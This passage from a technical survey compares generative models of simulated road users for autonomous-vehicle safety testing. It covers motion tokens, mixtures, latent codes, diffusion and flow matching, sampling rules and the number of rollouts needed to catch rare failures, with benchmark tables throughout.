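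Training for both models includes deliberate errors. The tokeniser sometimes picks one of the next nearest tokens instead of the nearest, then continues from the slightly wrong position that results. In Trajeglish, the target is still the token nearest to the recorded state, so the network is trained to recover from small mistakes like those it will make in a rollout.

This extra noise has mixed effects. When Wu and colleagues trained SMART on Waymo's data, adding noise to a version that already had road tokens slightly lowered its scores for interaction (from 0.807 to 0.801) and use of the road (from 0.840 to 0.837). When they trained it on nuPlan and tested it on Waymo's scenes, the same change raised the interaction score from 0.696 to 0.747. Philion and colleagues found a small improvement from noise when their model moved every road user in the scene, but warn that noise also blurs the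 positions of the other road users, which can make sim agents less responsive to them. This is a serious drawback for a safety test, because the sim agents have to react to a test vehicle that the model does not control.

### Better lists of movements

Since k-disks picks tokens from recorded movements, the vocabulary inherits the faults of the recordings. In *TrajTok*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) identify three. The vocabulary cannot contain a movement that is missing from the data. Its tokens for left and right differ. It can also include measurement errors, such as a car that appears to jump far sideways in half a second. The discarding step probably makes such errors more likely to get in, because outliers make up a growing share of what remains as the common movements are removed.

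TrajTok builds its vocabulary in four steps:

1. Add a mirror image of every recorded half-second movement, so that left and right have the same tokens.
2. Sort the movements by endpoint into a fine grid. For vehicles, each cell is 10 by 5 centimetres.
3. Drop cells that have few occupied neighbours, since their contents are probably noise, and add empty cells that lie among many occupied ones.
4. Give each remaining cell one token, which is the average of its movements. For a cell with no recorded movements, draw a smooth curve to its centre.

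The resulting vocabularies have 8,040 tokens for vehicles and about 3,000 each for pedestrians and cyclists. When Zhang and colleagues used them in SMART, its realism score rose from 0.7814 to 0.7852 under the 2025 rules, which was enough to place second in that year's competition.

Two other changes contributed to this gain. Zhang and colleagues gave each type of road user its own output layer, and they changed label smoothing, a technique that assigns a small part of the target probability (here 10%) to tokens other than the correct one. The standard version shares this part equally among all the tokens, including absurd ones, while theirs gives more of it to tokens close to the correct one. A second experiment, on part of the training data and under the 2024 rules, varied the size of the vocabulary:

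| Method | Tokens for vehicles | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| k-disks | 1,024 | 0.7414 |
| k-disks | 2,048 | 0.7446 |
| k-disks | 3,072 | 0.7429 |
| TrajTok | 2,062 | 0.7533 |
| TrajTok | 8,040 | 0.7579 |
| TrajTok | 12,057 | 0.7554 |

When both methods used about 2,000 vehicle tokens, TrajTok scored 0.0087 higher despite using fewer tokens for pedestrians and cyclists, so its advantage doesn't depend on a larger vocabulary. Each method's score peaks at a certain vocabulary size and then falls. Zhang and colleagues suggest that very large vocabularies are harder to fit and more sensitive to noise.

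The filter in step 3 could remove rare manoeuvres that matter for safety tests. If an emergency swerve appears only once in the recordings, its endpoint has no neighbours, as a measurement error would, so TrajTok would drop it. Simulated drivers could then swerve only as sharply as the remaining tokens allow.

Baidu protects unusual movements more directly. It groups the recorded movements by motion pattern, then runs k-disks within each group so that rare patterns get their own tokens. Before this, it smooths the recorded trajectories within limits on acceleration and curvature to deal with measurement errors.

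A third approach uses accelerations as tokens instead of recorded movements, and a simple motion rule works out the path. Wang and colleagues, in their study of methods borrowed from language models, compared a vocabulary of 169 such tokens with SMART's 2,048. The model predicted the next token correctly 46.0% of the time with the smaller vocabulary and 40.5% with SMART's, but it is easier to choose correctly from a shorter list. The average distance from the recording over eight seconds is fairer evidence, and it was also lower with the smaller vocabulary, at 3.13 metres against 3.53. However, a model with less varied rollouts can also have a lower average distance, so the result does not show that 169 tokens capture people's choices better.

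### Does a fixed list limit variety?

Hwang and colleagues object that a fixed vocabulary limits the diversity of simulated traffic. Any movement missing from the vocabulary is replaced by the closest one in it, so fine differences between drivers are lost.

Converting motion to tokens loses some detail. Philion and colleagues found that rounding put the headings in recorded trajectories off by 0.58 degrees on average. A small additional network, trained to recover the original heading from the tokens, reduced the error to 0.33 degrees. This raised Trajeglish's score for realistic motion from 0.3963 to 0.4065 and its overall score from 0.5312 to 0.5352. Wu and colleagues compared k-disks with a vocabulary learned by a neural network (a VQ-VAE). On Waymo's data, the learned vocabulary scored slightly higher for motion (0.461 against 0.453), which they attribute to the detail that k-disks loses.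 But when they trained on nuPlan and tested on Waymo's scenes, it scored only 0.687 for interaction, compared with 0.785 for k-disks, probably because it had overfitted its training data.

The loss reduces the precision of manoeuvres but has much less effect on which manoeuvres are possible. A sequence of ordinary tokens for moving off and braking can make a driver stop halfway through a turn, so this needs no special token. The same is true of repeated draws from a six-component mixture. Whether the model ever produces the right sequence depends on the probabilities it has learned.

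Developers can also restore the detail without giving up tokens. *VectorWorld* (2026) describes a simulator that uses 384 k-disks tokens and adds a learned correction to each one it chooses:

movement = chosen token + predicted correction

In training, the target for the correction is the difference between the recorded movement and its nearest token. The choice of token can then represent the decision, such as braking or moving off, while the correction sets the exact distance and angle. The correction is a single predicted value, so it makes the movement more precise without adding another random choice.

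Hwang and colleagues' own measurements suggest that replacing tokens with continuous movements does not in itself create more variety. They measured Cross-Pair Diversity (CPD) on 4% of Waymo's validation scenes, for models without further training:

| Model | Output | Realism score | CPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-ERD before further training | Continuous, by flow matching | 0.7836 | 0.1858 |
| SMART | Tokens | 0.7807 | 0.1655 |
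| TrajTok | Tokens | 0.7837 | 0.1587 |
| UniMM | Continuous, from a mixture | 0.7812 | 0.1514 |

UniMM can place a car anywhere, yet its rollouts were less spread out than those of either token model. TrajTok's vocabulary is wider and more finely divided than SMART's, but its rollouts were also less spread out, so gaps in SMART's vocabulary probably did not limit its variety. The flow-matching model, whose output is also continuous, had the most spread, about 12% more than SMART. It kept this advantage when Hwang and colleagues adjusted how freely each of the other models sampled. They attribute the advantage to both its continuous output and the method's ability to represent complicated distributions. However, more spread does not necessarily mean more modes.

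### Tokens with and without regression

By mid-2024 the best token models scored higher than the best mixture models, and there were several plausible reasons. Wu and colleagues argued that the fixed number of modes in a mixture may be too few to represent future behaviour. They also argued that next-token prediction has no such limit and models the interaction between road users at every step. Lin and colleagues tested such explanations in their UniMM framework by changing one feature at a time.

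They start by observing that a token model is an anchor-based mixture whose components have no width. Each component has all its probability on its anchor, so choosing a component fully determines the trajectory. In winner-takes-all training, the network therefore has nothing to adjust in the loss term for the winner's trajectory, and the remaining term, for classification, is exactly the loss for predicting the next token.

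The difference between the two families is therefore whether the network also learns to shift the chosen anchor towards the recorded path, which is called regression. Lin and colleagues trained both versions with the same 2,048 anchors and the same half-second predictions. They trained each version once on recorded states and once on closed-loop samples, which contain states that the model's own movements produce. These are the realism scores on 150 validation scenes:

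| Training inputs | Tokens only | With regression | Gain from regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded states (open loop) | 0.6666 | 0.7361 | 0.0695 |
| Closed-loop samples | 0.7591 | 0.7674 | 0.0083 |

The training inputs mattered more than the type of output. Closed-loop samples raised the token version's score by 0.0925 and that of the version with regression by 0.0313. The version with regression scored higher both with and without these samples, so token models' lead cannot have come from the tokens themselves. Although 150 scenes are too few to be sure about a gap of 0.0083, the result held after training on the full dataset, with test scores of 0.7621 for the token version and 0.7675 for the version with regression.

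### Why token models already trained in closed loop

Lin and colleagues make closed-loop samples from a recording as follows:

1. Start from the recorded states.
2. At each half-second, find which of the model's possible movements comes closest to what the road user actually did.
3. Move the road user by that movement and use the resulting state as input for the next step.
4. Keep the recorded future as the target.

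For a token model, steps 2 and 3 are the rolling matching that Philion and colleagues designed to keep rounding errors small. Tokenising a path therefore produces closed-loop samples with no extra work. Trajeglish and SMART train on the rebuilt paths, which contain small errors, while mixture models such as MVTE train on the exact recorded paths.

In the creeping driver example, rolling matching teaches the network to catch up when the car has fallen behind. After the first step, the input is a car that is 4 centimetres too far back, and the correct next token is the longer one. With matching from recorded states, every input is exact and the correct token is always the 10-centimetre one. In a rollout, a network trained this way moves the car too slowly and has not learned to make up the difference. Regression would solve much of this problem, since it can stretch the 10-centimetre token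 to 14. This probably explains why regression added so much to the model trained on recorded states and so little to the other.

These samples are closed-loop only in a limited sense, because the road user always takes the movement nearest to the recording and the inputs therefore stay close to it. They prepare the network for its own small errors, but not for what follows when a driver who waited in the recording turns first in the simulation. Letting the model follow its own random draws during training, as later fine-tuning of SMART does, exposes it to more of these situations.

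The method does not transfer directly to mixture models, because many of them predict several seconds ahead. If step 2 compares movements over four seconds, it chooses the one that best fits where the driver will be four seconds later, so the input contains a hint about the answer. For example, a driver who is about to turn would already veer slightly towards the turn in the input. The network learns to use this hint, which is not available in simulation. Lin and colleagues call this shortcut learning. It lowered the score of their anchor-based model with four-second predictions from 0.7570 with recorded states to 0.7475.

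Comparing movements over only the first half-second removed the hint, but the samples then followed the anchor that was best over half a second, while the network was still learning to choose the one that was best over four seconds. The score rose only to 0.7504. It reached 0.7666 when the researchers used half a second for both choices and still trained the predicted path over four seconds. A SMART token avoids both the hint and the mismatch because it lasts exactly as long as the interval between predictions.

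With suitable samples, models very different from token models achieved similar scores. Lin and colleagues' anchor-free mixture, which has only six components, improved from 0.7409 to 0.7624 on the 150 scenes. On the test set it scored 0.7628, marginally above the 0.7621 of their token version, which has 2,048 components. So the large vocabulary was not essential for a high realism score either, provided that each component could adapt its path to the scene.

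Tokens still have a practical advantage. A tokeniser needs only the list of movements to produce closed-loop samples, whereas a model with regression normally has to run its network at every step to see where its predictions lead. Training the half-second anchor-based model this way took about 43 hours, compared with 11 for the token version. Lin and colleagues cut this to 11 hours by moving road users along the unadjusted anchors when preparing samples, which is the same as tokenising the path, without lowering the realism score (0.7674 against 0.7658).

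## Hidden variables, goals and diffusion models

A mixture model chooses from a fixed list of components, and a token model from a fixed list of movements. Some simulators instead use a network to turn random numbers into traffic, so their developers need not decide in advance how many behaviours a driver can have.

### One random code for a whole scene

Suo, Regalado and colleagues (2021), in *TrafficSim*, get variety from a hidden variable. This is a set of numbers, or code, that stands for what the map and past movements do not show, such as each driver's goal and style. The probability of a future Y, given the map and past movements X, is

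P(Y | X) = ∫ P(Y | X, Z) P(Z | X) dZ

where Z is the code. The integral plays the role of the sum in a mixture model, but Z can take infinitely many values. Every half second, the simulation goes through three steps:

1. One network computes P(Z | X), and the simulator draws a code from it, with a part for each road user.
2. A second network, the decoder, turns the code into a five-second plan for all road users together.
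3. The simulator moves everyone half a second along the plan, then draws a new code.

The decoder is deterministic, so a single draw of the code determines what every road user does. If the code makes an oncoming driver turn, it can also make the approaching car brake. In TrafficSim's 12-second simulations, 0.50% of road users collided, compared with 11.00% for a forecasting model that treated each road user separately. The forecasting model's simulations varied far more, with the two most different rule-abiding rollouts of a scene 7.15 metres apart on average, against 2.50 metres for TrafficSim. Suo and colleagues warn that unrealistic behaviour can raise this measure.

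### When the code carries too little

Training uses a third network, which computes a code from the recorded future. The decoder must rebuild that future from the code, and the loss is

error of the rebuilt future + β × KL(code given the future ‖ code given the past)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much information the code contains about the future beyond what the past already provides. Training needs this term because a simulation has no recorded future, so the simulator has to draw codes using only the past. The term also penalises this extra information, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

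The left turn illustrates the effect of a high β, here 20, when the error is the squared distance. After three seconds, 70% of drivers are at 0 metres, 27% are at 20 metres and 3% have stopped at 5 metres.

| What the code tells apart | Reduction in squared error | Information needed | Price at β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who turn first and all others | 77.2 | 0.58 nats | 11.7 |
| Drivers who stop halfway and those who wait | 0.7 | 0.13 nats | 2.5 |

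A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. The gain from separating the drivers who turn first is well above the information penalty, but the gain from separating the hesitant ones is not, so the trained model would have drivers who wait and drivers who go, but none who stop in the lane. With β at 1, the code would keep all three groups.

The code can also become useless. If the decoder can produce variety by itself, for example by sampling motion tokens, it may reconstruct the recordings equally well without the code. Training then favours a code that contains no information, a failure called posterior collapse, and changing the code has no effect on the simulated traffic. Suo and colleagues chose a deterministic decoder to encourage the code to carry all of the variety. If such a decoder ignored the code, it could produce only one future per scene, usually close to an average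 of the possible futures.

### Drawing a route before driving

Some models first draw an intention that has a clear meaning, then drive towards it. *Symphony* (Igl, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a simulator developed at Waymo, uses this step to restore variety lost through a method meant to prevent collisions and road departures. That method runs 16 rollouts of a scene in parallel. Every two seconds, a discriminator, a network trained to tell simulated behaviour from recorded behaviour, scores the rollouts, and the simulator replaces the worse half with copies of the better half.

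This pruning works well against collisions, but it favours whatever the model finds easiest to simulate. Igl and colleagues measured the loss of variety at places where the road branches. They compared how sharply the branches curved that simulated and recorded drivers took, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is the square of the Jensen–Shannon distance. These are the results on Waymo's internal data:

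| Method | Scenes with a collision | Divergence between distributions (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded drivers | 16.65% | 2.82 |
| With pruning | 1.84% | 5.28 |
| With pruning and routes | 1.80% | 1.24 |

With pruning alone, too few simulated drivers turned right. This error did not show up in the distance from the recording to the closest rollout, which hardly depends on how often each behaviour occurs and improved slightly, from 2.16 to 2.07 metres.

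To restore variety, a separate network draws a route for each simulated driver at the start. It chooses among up to 200 possible lane sequences, with probabilities learned from the routes that people took. All 16 parallel rollouts share the same route, so pruning can remove bad ways of driving it without changing how often each route is chosen.

The benefit was less clear on the public Waymo Open Motion Dataset, where the divergence was 1.32 for imitation, 5.84 with pruning, and 2.82 (standard error 1.13) with pruning and routes. In these tests, the model controlled only the recording vehicle and one other vehicle, while everyone else followed their recorded tracks.

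A route also doesn't specify the choice that matters most in the left-turn example, which is whether to wait or go first. Drivers follow the same lanes either way, so pruning could still remove one of the two behaviours. Igl and colleagues leave measures of how often drivers pass or yield to future work.

### Why a fixed intention helps

If a model drew a new intention every half second for the driver waiting to turn left, with a 30% chance of "go" each time, only about 12% (0.7⁶) of drivers would have waited throughout the first six draws, or three seconds, instead of 70%. About 83% would have moved off at one of the first five draws, and 70% of these would draw "wait" half a second later. So about 58% of drivers would start to turn and then brake, compared with 3% in the example.

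A trained network does better than this because its input includes past movement, and a car that is already turning usually keeps going. But a driver stopped at the line looks the same whether they are determined to wait or about to go. A token model can handle this by giving "hold back" a probability of about 94% at every half-second draw, though small errors in that probability compound over successive draws. If the model instead draws the intention once and keeps it, it only has to learn the 70% probability of holding back, and the movement that follows is consistent with that intention.

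The drawback is that people change their minds for good reasons. A driver who intends to go first should give way if the test vehicle speeds up. A fixed route allows this because it determines where the driver goes but not when. A fixed decision to go first would need a network that can override it.

### Destination, personality and style

*TrafficBots* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2023) gives each road user two hidden variables, a destination, which is a piece of road on the map, and a personality, which is a code of 16 numbers. The simulator draws both at the start and keeps them fixed for the whole rollout. Nothing after that is random, so all variety comes from these two draws.

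The researchers estimate each driver's destination by extending the recorded path along the map, rather than using the last recorded position. If a car is standing at a red light when the recording ends, a model trained to reach that position would learn that the driver wanted to stop there. Once a simulated driver reaches the destination, they continue without one.

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts by removing or changing them. For each version, they generated six futures per scene and measured the average distance from the recording to the closest one:

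| Version | Distance to the closest future |
|---|---|
| Destination and fixed personality | 1.49 m |
| No destination | 1.53 m |
| Weaker price on information in the personality | 1.65 m |
| No personality | 1.66 m |
| New personality at every step | 1.81 m |

The version without a destination has to represent every difference between drivers through the personality. Zhang and colleagues attribute its worse result to averaging. The personality is drawn from a single bell curve, which suits gradual differences, such as speed, better than a choice between two roads. However, the result is only 0.04 metres worse.

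Redrawing the personality at every step, as TrafficSim does with its code, gave the worst result. The researchers' explanation is that a new code at every step can hold so much detail that the model memorises the recording, so the result may not be direct evidence for fixed intentions. When they gave this version codes computed from the recorded future, it rebuilt that future to within 0.49 metres, compared with 0.80 metres for the standard version, but it worked badly with codes drawn without the recording. Lowering the penalty on information in the code had the same effect. A high penalty therefore makes the code lose rare behaviour, while a low one fills it with details that are useless in simulation.

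Zhang and colleagues also point to a problem with decoding everyone's plan together. If each simulated driver's movement depends on the private codes of all the others, the simulator needs a code for the test vehicle too, but it has none when outside software drives that vehicle. In TrafficBots, drivers react only to the positions and movements they can observe.

NIVA, the model in *On Learning Closed-Loop Probabilistic Multi-Agent Simulator*, has three levels. At the start, the simulator draws a driving style from a normal distribution and one of six intentions for each road user. At each later step, the network uses both, together with the surrounding traffic, to compute a normal distribution for the road user's next movement. The simulator draws the noise used to sample from this distribution only once per road user, so a driver who starts out faster than the network's average stays faster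 for the whole rollout.

The six intentions have the same probabilities in every scene, so for 70% of drivers to wait at one junction and 90% at another, the network must turn the same mixture of intentions and styles into different behaviour at each. In the paper's example of one road user, changing the intention led to two left turns into different lanes and one drive straight ahead, while changing the style made the driving more aggressive. The paper does not compare the shares of these behaviours with those of real drivers. NIVA, which has only about a million parameters, scored 0.7543 for realism under the 2024 rules, slightly below SMART's 0.7591.

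### From noise to a trajectory

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, start from random noise and remove it step by step. In *Versatile Behavior Diffusion for Generalized Traffic Agent Simulation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the result is a list of accelerations and turning rates for up to 64 road users over the next eight seconds. Training repeats three steps:

1. Convert the recorded paths of a scene into accelerations and turning rates, u.
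2. Pick a noise level k from 0 to 50 and mix u with random noise ε: ũₖ = √ᾱₖ u + √(1 − ᾱₖ) ε. The factor ᾱₖ falls from 1 to almost 0 as k rises, so ũ₅₀ is practically pure noise.
3. Train a network, the denoiser, to recover the recorded paths from ũₖ, the map and the current state of the scene.

To generate a future, the simulator runs this in reverse:

1. Draw pure noise for all road users.
2. Let the denoiser estimate the clean result.
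3. Take a weighted average of this estimate and the noisy values, and add a smaller amount of new noise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise is left.

The denoiser learns by reducing the distance between its output and the recording, the same objective that makes a simple imitation model produce the average of all modes. A diffusion model starts from that average but then moves away from it. The table below shows the best possible estimate of the left-turning driver's position after three seconds, at three stages of one run. The noise level is the standard deviation, in metres, of the bell-curve noise added to the true position.

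| Remaining noise | Noisy position | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 30 m | 5.7 m |
| 5 m | 12 m | 12.4 m |
| 2 m | 15 m | 20.0 m |

At first the noisy position gives almost no information about what the driver did, and the best estimate is close to the average of all drivers, 5.55 metres. At 12 metres with moderate noise, the driver has probably gone first but may be waiting, so the estimate lies between the two positions. In the last row, only a driver who went first could plausibly have produced the noisy position, so the estimate is exactly that mode. Other random draws lead to 0 metres, and a few lead to 5 metres. With a perfect denoiser, the three outcomes occur in the correct proportions, although nobody specified that there are three.

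Real denoisers fall short of this. Huang and colleagues say that varied samples are difficult to get when the denoiser relies heavily on the scene. In their tests, rates of collisions and road departures were low after the first denoising step. Further steps increased the rollouts' average distance from the recording but brought the closest rollout nearer to it, which they take as a sign of greater variety. This may be because an early estimate is close to an average, as the table above suggests. A developer who cuts denoising steps to save time may therefore lose modes without seeing it in the collision rate.

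Denoising all road users' paths together also helps make the paths compatible with one another. In 500 scenes chosen for their interactions, 5.61% of vehicles collided when selected road users each followed their own most likely path, compared with 2.47% under the diffusion model.

### Replanning without starting again

A sim agent has to respond to the test vehicle, so a diffusion model must keep replanning. If each plan starts from new noise, the model draws a new future each time, and a driver can switch from going to waiting, as in the half-second example. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of replanning on realism in *SceneDiffuser*. Their model needs 16 denoising steps for an eight-second plan. Its realism score was 0.730 with a single plan but fell to 0.492 when it replanned ten times a second, because each plan could contradict the one before and errors accumulated.

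Their solution, amortised diffusion, carries the old plan forward:

1. Generate an eight-second plan with the usual 16 steps.
2. Add noise to it that increases with time, from almost none for the next movement to pure noise for the eighth second.
3. At every tenth of a second, run the denoiser once over the whole plan, carry out the nearest movement, shift the plan forward and add new noise at the far end.

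A driver's next movements are then nearly settled, while the distant future is still open. New information, such as the test vehicle braking, can change the plan at every step. At ten updates a second, the score was 0.673, or 0.703 with a larger model. This is better than full replanning but below the 0.736 that the larger model reached with a single fixed plan, which cannot react to new information.

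The scores are not strictly comparable with those of other entrants to the Waymo challenge, because Jiang and colleagues gave their model recorded data on when each road user was visible and moved the test vehicle and the other road users in one step instead of using two separate models.

### Flow matching with rules for each type of road user

Flow matching replaces the noisy path of a diffusion model with a straight line. It joins a noise value x₀ to a recorded value x₁:

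x_λ = (1 − λ) x₀ + λ x₁

λ runs from 0 to 1, and the velocity along the line is x₁ − x₀. If the noise x₀ is 4 and the recorded value x₁ is 20, the velocity is 16, and the value a quarter of the way along the line is 8. In training, the network learns to predict the velocity from x_λ, λ and the scene. Many lines from different noise values to different recordings pass through the same point, and the network learns their average velocity there. As in diffusion, the first sampling steps move towards the average of the modes, and later steps move towards one of them.

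Hwang and colleagues use this method in the first stage of training Flow-ERD, before a second stage in closed loop. For each tenth of a second, the network generates each road user's forward movement, sideways movement and change in heading. It plans two seconds at a time, and the simulator carries out the first half second of each plan. The network generates each plan from random noise in 16 small steps along the predicted velocity, with no further randomness added.

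The simulator then converts these numbers into positions with different rules for different road users. A pedestrian can step sideways, so the simulator uses all three numbers as they are. A car or bicycle cannot, so the simulator ignores the sideways number and moves the centre of the vehicle by

a · sin(h/2)/(h/2) along the halfway heading, and 2r · sin(h/2) at right angles to it

where a is the forward movement, h is the change in heading in radians, and r is the distance from the vehicle's centre to the point that does not slide when it turns. The halfway heading is the direction midway between the old and new headings. The second term is there because the centre lies ahead of that point, so it moves towards the inside of the turn even though the point itself does not slide. If r is 1.4 metres and the heading changes by 2 degrees, the centre moves about 5 centimetres sideways.

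The recordings contain only the centres of vehicles, so Hwang and colleagues had to estimate r. They set it to a fixed share of a vehicle's length, with one share for cars and another for bicycles, both calculated from recorded turns. They also converted each recording into training targets one step at a time, starting each step from the position that the rule produced in the previous one. Motion tokenisers do the same to stop rounding errors from building up.

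Without these rules, a small sideways error would become part of the next input, and the network would have to continue from a movement that no car can make. On Waymo's test set, the model scored 0.4955 for realistic motion, the highest of any model compared before further training.

### More spread from cars that slide

Before its second training stage, Flow-ERD produced more varied rollouts than the token and mixture models. Its Cross-Pair Diversity (CPD), the average distance between rollouts of the same scene, was 0.1858, compared with 0.1655 for SMART, the next highest.

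To test the motion rules, Hwang and colleagues gave all road users the same rule and trained the model again. The results are for 4% of the validation scenes:

| Motion rule | Realism score | Realistic motion | Interaction | Use of the road | CPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 0.7836 | 0.4914 | 0.8096 | 0.9172 | 0.1858 |
| Everyone can move sideways | 0.7823 | 0.4905 | 0.8063 | 0.9182 | 0.2046 |
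| Nobody can move sideways | 0.7824 | 0.4910 | 0.8091 | 0.9144 | 0.1843 |

Letting cars and bicycles slide sideways raised CPD by 0.0188, almost as much as Flow-ERD's lead of 0.0203 over SMART. The extra spread contains no new decisions by drivers, so it is not plausible variety. The score for realistic motion fell by only 0.0009. A developer looking only at the realism scores would hardly notice the fault, and one who also looked at CPD might mistake it for an improvement.

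Flow-ERD's lead does not necessarily come from a similar fault. Its cars cannot slide, and their motion is more realistic than SMART's by the benchmark's measure. But its motion rules do not prevent other errors that raise CPD, such as braking for no reason.

### What the variety costs in computing time

Models that sample a latent code once and then run a network once per step need little compute. Diffusion and flow matching need several network passes for each plan.

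| Model | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficSim | 12 seconds of traffic, updated every 2 to 0.5 seconds | 0.24–0.83 s |
| TrafficBots | One tenth-second step, with 16 simulations in parallel | About 10 ms |
| NIVA | One scenario | 28–43 ms |
| Versatile Behavior Diffusion | One eight-second plan, with 5 to 50 denoising steps | 0.16–1.48 s |
| Flow-ERD | One eight-second rollout | 2.09 s |

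The reported run times come from different graphics processors and measure different things, so only large differences mean much. TrafficBots needs about 0.8 seconds for 16 eight-second simulations on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer card from 2018. Flow-ERD needs 2.09 seconds for one on an A100, a data-centre processor. Versatile Behavior Diffusion needs between 1.3 and 11.8 seconds per simulation on an RTX 4090 when it replans every second.

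SceneDiffuser takes 16 × 80 = 1,280 network passes to simulate eight seconds of traffic when it replans fully ten times a second, and 96 with amortised diffusion.

Computing time can decide how researchers test a model. The Waymo challenge asks for about 1.4 million rollouts, which at 11.8 seconds each would take one processor more than six months. According to Jiang and colleagues, replanning every second on the full test set was infeasible for Versatile Behavior Diffusion, so its benchmark entry did not replan at all. A later version of the Versatile Behavior Diffusion paper by Huang and colleagues describes replanning every second. Both papers list the same score, 0.720, so it is unclear whether the scored agents could react.

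A safety test needs far more traffic than a benchmark does. Flow-ERD runs 3.83 times faster than real time. At that speed, a single processor would take over five months to simulate the 15,000 hours of traffic that NeuralNDE simulated. A developer estimating a crash rate with such a model needs many processors, or importance sampling to concentrate the computation on dangerous encounters.

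## Drawing samples and keeping agents consistent

With any kind of model, a simulator needs a rule for drawing one movement from the many possible ones the model predicts. Some rules, such as always taking the most likely movement, hide modes that the model has learned.

### Temperature and cut-offs

Plain sampling picks each option as often as the model's probabilities imply. Developers of token-based simulators often change the probabilities first, using methods from language models. One is temperature, for which *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives this formula:

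p_T(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the network's score for option i and T is the temperature. At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Lowering T concentrates probability on the highest-scoring option, and raising it spreads probability more evenly across the options.

Developers can also cut off the least likely options. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable options. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, adds options from most to least probable until their total probability reaches p. The simulator then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100% and samples from them.

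The table applies these rules to a model that has the correct shares for the left turn and treats the turn as a single choice between three options. The last column uses the failure rates from the earlier example, 0.2% against a driver who turns first and 10% against one who stops halfway.

| Rule | Waits | Turns first | Stops halfway | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely option | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
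| Temperature 0.5 | 86.9% | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.042% |
| Top 2 options | 72.2% | 27.8% | 0% | 0.056% |
| Plain sampling | 70% | 27% | 3% | 0.354% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 60.5% | 32.1% | 7.4% | 0.805% |

Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 gives the same result as keeping the top two options, waiting and turning first, because their combined probability is 97%. Either cut-off changes the probabilities of these two common modes by only a few percentage points but removes about five-sixths of the failures.

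Developers have good reason to cut off the tail of the distribution, because a network gives a little probability to movements that no driver would make. If those movements have a combined probability of 1% at each draw, about 15% of simulated road users will make at least one in an eight-second rollout of 16 draws.

In a token model, the cut-off applies to short movements, so it can remove a mode without anyone noticing. Suppose a driver has started to turn, and the model gives 90% to driving on and 10% to braking. Driving on is spread over 30 tokens with 3% each, and braking over 40 tokens with 0.25% each. Keeping only the 32 most probable tokens then retains all 30 for driving on but only two for braking, so the probability of braking falls from 10% to about 0.6%. Since 30% of drivers start to turn, the share of all drivers who stop halfway drops from 3% to about 0.2%, even though the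 vocabulary still contains every token needed.

Temperature also has a larger effect when a decision takes many draws. Suppose each token covers half a second and a driver has a 94.2% chance of holding back at each draw. At a temperature of 1, 70% of such drivers are still waiting after six draws, or three seconds. Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowers the chance per draw to 86.5%, and only 42% are still waiting after three seconds. At a temperature of 0.5, 98% are still waiting.

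### Measured effects

Philion and colleagues found that Trajeglish's realism score was sensitive to these settings. Under WOSAC's original rules, a temperature of 1.5 with no cut-off scored 0.5312 on the validation set, against 0.5176 for a temperature of 1.25 with top-p sampling at 0.995. They used 1.5 for the entry that took first place. They attribute the difference to the scoring, which penalises a model much more for missing a behaviour than for getting its probability wrong. A high temperature, they say, helps the model cover more behaviours.

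After Waymo corrected its collision and road-departure checks, the best temperature was 1.0. Trajeglish scored 0.6437 at 1.0 and 0.6078 at 1.5, and most of the difference came from interactions and use of the road. The flatter distribution at 1.5 probably sent more cars off the road or into each other, which the old checks measured less accurately. Tuning the temperature to the old score would have made rare movements too likely at every draw.

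Hwang and colleagues varied the sampling settings of four models and measured both realism and Cross-Pair Diversity (CPD). For SMART, TrajTok and UniMM, they changed k in top-k sampling. Their own model uses flow matching, which has no list of options to cut, so they scaled the starting noise instead, using the version of the model from before its second training stage. At a noise scale of 1.05, it had a realism score of 0.7840, against 0.7836 in their main comparison. No value of k gave any of the other three models an equally good combination of realism and CPD.

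The sweep makes it unlikely that badly chosen settings alone explain the other models' smaller spread, but it does not show which modes the extra spread contains. In one scene that Hwang and colleagues illustrate, SMART drove the test vehicle straight ahead in almost every rollout, but this could come from the model's probabilities or from a cut-off. Zhang and colleagues' TrajTok report lists SMART's entry in the 2025 competition as "SMART_topk32".

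The noise scale can change the mix of modes differently from temperature. Suppose a perfect flow-matching model generates only one number for the left-turning driver, the distance covered in three seconds. Sampling paths in one dimension cannot cross, so the generated distances keep the order of the noise values. The lowest 70% of noise values become drivers who wait, the next 3% drivers who stop halfway, and the highest 27% drivers who turn first. If the developer multiplies the noise by 1.5, the shares become about 64%, 2% and 34%. The rare mode shrinks because it lies between the other two, whereas a temperature of 1.5 more than doubled it. A real model generates many numbers at once, so the effect on a particular mode is hard to predict.

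A fixed k treats a car on an empty road and a driver at a contested junction alike. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rollout from Sampling*, argue that this neglects less probable but plausible movements where interactions matter most. They set k at each step from the entropy H of the model's distribution, which is low when one movement dominates and high when several are plausible:

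k = k_min + (k_max − k_min) / (1 + e^(−H))

Since entropy is never negative, the fraction 1/(1 + e^(−H)) never falls below one half, so k stays in the upper half of its range. With limits of 10 and 50, for example, k would be 30 when the model is certain (H = 0) and about 45 at an entropy of 2. The method raised SMART's score from 0.7591 to 0.7675 under the 2024 rules, but it combines the sampling rule with further training, so the gain from sampling alone is unclear.

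### How many rollouts a rare failure needs

Even with the correct probabilities, a developer can draw too few futures. The chance that n independent rollouts contain an event of probability p at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In 32 rollouts of the left turn, the chance of seeing a driver stop halfway at least once is 62%, and the chance of seeing the test vehicle fail at least once is 11%. Raising the chance of seeing a failure to 95% takes about 845 rollouts. Estimating the failure rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 28,000.

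*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports tests of a car that follows the Intelligent Driver Model at a simulated junction, with random noise in its sensors. About 800 million runs over three weeks produced 5,020 failures, or about one in 160,000.

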